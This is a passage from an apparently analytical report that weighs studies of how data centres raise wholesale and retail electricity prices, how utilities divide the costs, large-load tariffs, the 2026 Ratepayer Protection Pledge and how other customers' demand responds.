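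The $3.44 estimate seems too large to be the effect of one opening. It is nearly a tenth of a $40 wholesale price, and more than Kay and colleagues attribute nationally to all data centres combined. Data centres probably open where other demand is growing too, so the estimate may include the effect of that growth. The congestion figures are more plausible, because a large load beside a full transmission line should raise the price there. Households see little of that increase on their bills, since utilities spread such charges over their whole territory.

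The retail increase appeared only at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Ryu and Hiatt found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers. The brief suggests that smaller utilities are less able to protect themselves against wholesale price changes. It also describes the retail figures as associations that may overstate the effect, because fast-growing areas attract data centres and have higher rates for other reasons.

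A working paper from Georgia Tech, *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry* by Yue and Zeng (2026), finds a larger effect. In counties that share their utility with few others, electricity prices rose by about 5.0% after a data centre arrived, and residential rates by 3.6%. Elsewhere the estimates were smaller or indistinguishable from zero. Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to measurement, because a utility that serves many counties spreads the cost among all of them. Beer and colleagues object that the median new data centre was only 10 MW and that the counties are not typical. Both objections are fair, because a data centre that small could move rates by 5% only at a small utility, and the comparison cannot rule out that developers chose places already growing quickly. Alvarez and colleagues, using a different method, also find higher prices, but only some years later.

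Even the estimates that find increases account for little of the recent rise in bills. Utility Dive reports that US residential rates rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Data centres' electricity use roughly tripled between 2018 and 2025, which is about 1.6 doublings. At 0.62% per doubling, that growth implies an increase of about 1%.

### The break in 2025

Findings depend on the period studied as well as the method. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University review supported by Google's charity, finds that average retail prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024. States where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases. In 2025, however, residential prices rose at more than twice the rate of inflation. Average prices in Virginia and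 Texas, which had been falling in real terms, rose that year.

Watten and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2024, so they describe a grid that mostly had spare capacity. They also leave out the capacity charges that began to reach PJM's customers in June 2025. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) shows the same association between growing demand and lower prices, with or without large data-centre loads, but cites PJM as a warning that past trends may not predict future prices.

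Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the increase in PJM's capacity price for 2025/26 to growth in demand, mainly from data centres. The market monitor's 63% is a share of the year's total charges, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The monitor's method removes only the data centres, while the E3 method changes the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, so that the shares add up to 100%. Marshall (2026) reports in *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* that the monitor has called the effect on customers "very large" and "not reversible".

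Comparisons between states can also understate the effect of data centres in PJM. Data centres in Virginia help to raise a capacity price that customers in New Jersey and Maryland pay too, so New Jersey looks like a state where bills rose without many data centres, and Virginia looks cheap beside it. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighbouring states and found a small rise, but the highway instrument had almost no predictive power in that test (F = 0.6), so the result is inconclusive. Local studies can overstate the effect on household bills. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite one that found increases of up to 20% in wholesale prices near data centres, compared with places more than 150 miles away, but households do not pay the price at a single point on the grid.

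Bills can change even when the rules for sharing costs work properly. E3's study for the Virginia legislature's audit commission found that data centres were paying their share of the costs, but that rapid growth was unlikely to lower rates soon because the state would need so many new power plants and lines.

### Dividing the costs

A regulator divides a utility's costs among groups of customers, mainly in proportion to each group's energy use, demand at the peak and number of customers. Costs shift to other customers when data centres pay less than their share. Even when every group pays its share, rates can rise for everyone if total costs grow faster than sales. Beer and colleagues found no quantitative evidence of past cost shifting in 11 studies, but this does not rule out other effects on bills.

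One of those studies, which Amazon funded, found that a typical 100 MW Amazon data centre paid its utility $3.4 million a year more than it cost to serve. If a utility sells 10 million MWh a year to other customers at the wholesale price, a 34-cent increase per MWh in that price would cancel the benefit.

Many utilities now have separate rates for very large customers, known as large-load tariffs. Beer and colleagues count 38 since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. The usual terms are long contracts, deposits, fees for leaving early, payment in advance for dedicated equipment, and a minimum charge on 70 to 90% of the capacity the customer ordered.

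Suppose a utility spends $12 million a year on lines for a 300 MW data centre and charges it $40,000 per MW to recover the money. If the data centre draws only 100 MW, it pays $4 million and other customers cover the other $8 million. If it must pay for at least 80% of the 300 MW, or 240 MW, it pays $9.6 million and other customers cover $2.4 million.

These tariffs work best for equipment that serves a single site, and less well in two other cases. A plant or line may last 40 years but the contract only 15, which leaves other customers with the risk for the remaining 25. A cost-of-service tariff also does not compensate other customers for a higher wholesale price, the $20 in the first example. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* attributes 68% of a modelled increase of 1.64 cents per kWh for Texas households to higher wholesale prices.

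The tariffs also do not always cover connection costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists identified 130 transmission projects for data centres in seven PJM states in 2024, costing $4.36 billion, and found that only six were described as free to other customers. Customers repay such projects over decades, so this total greatly exceeds what they paid in 2024, although Rivera Rivota and colleagues treat it as a charge that households have already paid. Beer and colleagues point out that some data centres may have contributed through contracts that the filings do not show. Utilities earn a return on what they build, which gives them little reason to keep these costs down, and confidential contracts make it hard for outsiders to check who pays.

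### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation their data centres need, to pay for all grid upgrades, and to negotiate separate rates under which they pay whether or not they use the power.

Most tariffs don't address increases in the wholesale price, which promised new generation could prevent if it added enough supply. That supply has to be additional, though, and the output of a reactor that is already running usually isn't.

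Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that the pledge has no accountability mechanism, incentives or penalties, and depends on negotiations between the companies, utilities and state regulators. Enforceable rules come mainly from the states. Oregon's law requires utilities to charge data centres a different rate from other industries, and Delaware's regulator stopped new connections above 25 MW while it worked on a tariff. Most large-load tariffs are so new that regulators have not yet tested them in a full review of rates. The GRID Act, a Senate bill that was still a proposal in June, would go much further by barring data centres above 20 MW from the grid unless they could show that they do not raise other customers' prices.

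### How much less other customers use

Customers use somewhat less electricity when rates rise and somewhat more when rates fall. In 2025, US data centres used about 234 TWh and all other US customers used about 3,900 TWh. The table applies three of the estimates above to the whole country, first with the short-run demand elasticity of 0.1 and then with the long-run elasticity of 0.38 from the meta-analysis by Kudela and colleagues.

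| Change in other customers' rates | Change in their use, short run | Change in their use, long run |
|---|---|---|
| −6% (Watten and colleagues) | +24 TWh | +90 TWh |
| +1% (from Ryu and Hiatt's retail figure) | −4 TWh | −15 TWh |
| +5% (Georgia Tech, as if it held everywhere) | −20 TWh | −75 TWh |

If other customers' average rate rises by 1%, they cut their electricity use by an amount equal to about 2% of data centres' use in the short run and 6% in the long run. With a 5% rise, the figures are 8% and 32%. The last row overstates the likely national effect because the estimate comes from counties with small utilities. Displacement is negative in the top row because customers respond to their average rate. If a data centre lowers that rate, they use more, and total demand grows by more than the data centre's own load. The formula for the added share cannot produce this result because it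 assumed that other users face the higher wholesale price.

When rates rise, most households pay more and use only slightly less electricity. In the first example, a household that uses 10 MWh a year would respond to a 5% rise by using 50 kWh less, and its annual bill would still go up by about $54. But for the roughly 24% of US households that could not pay an electricity bill in full in 2024, a higher rate may mean going without heating or cooling.
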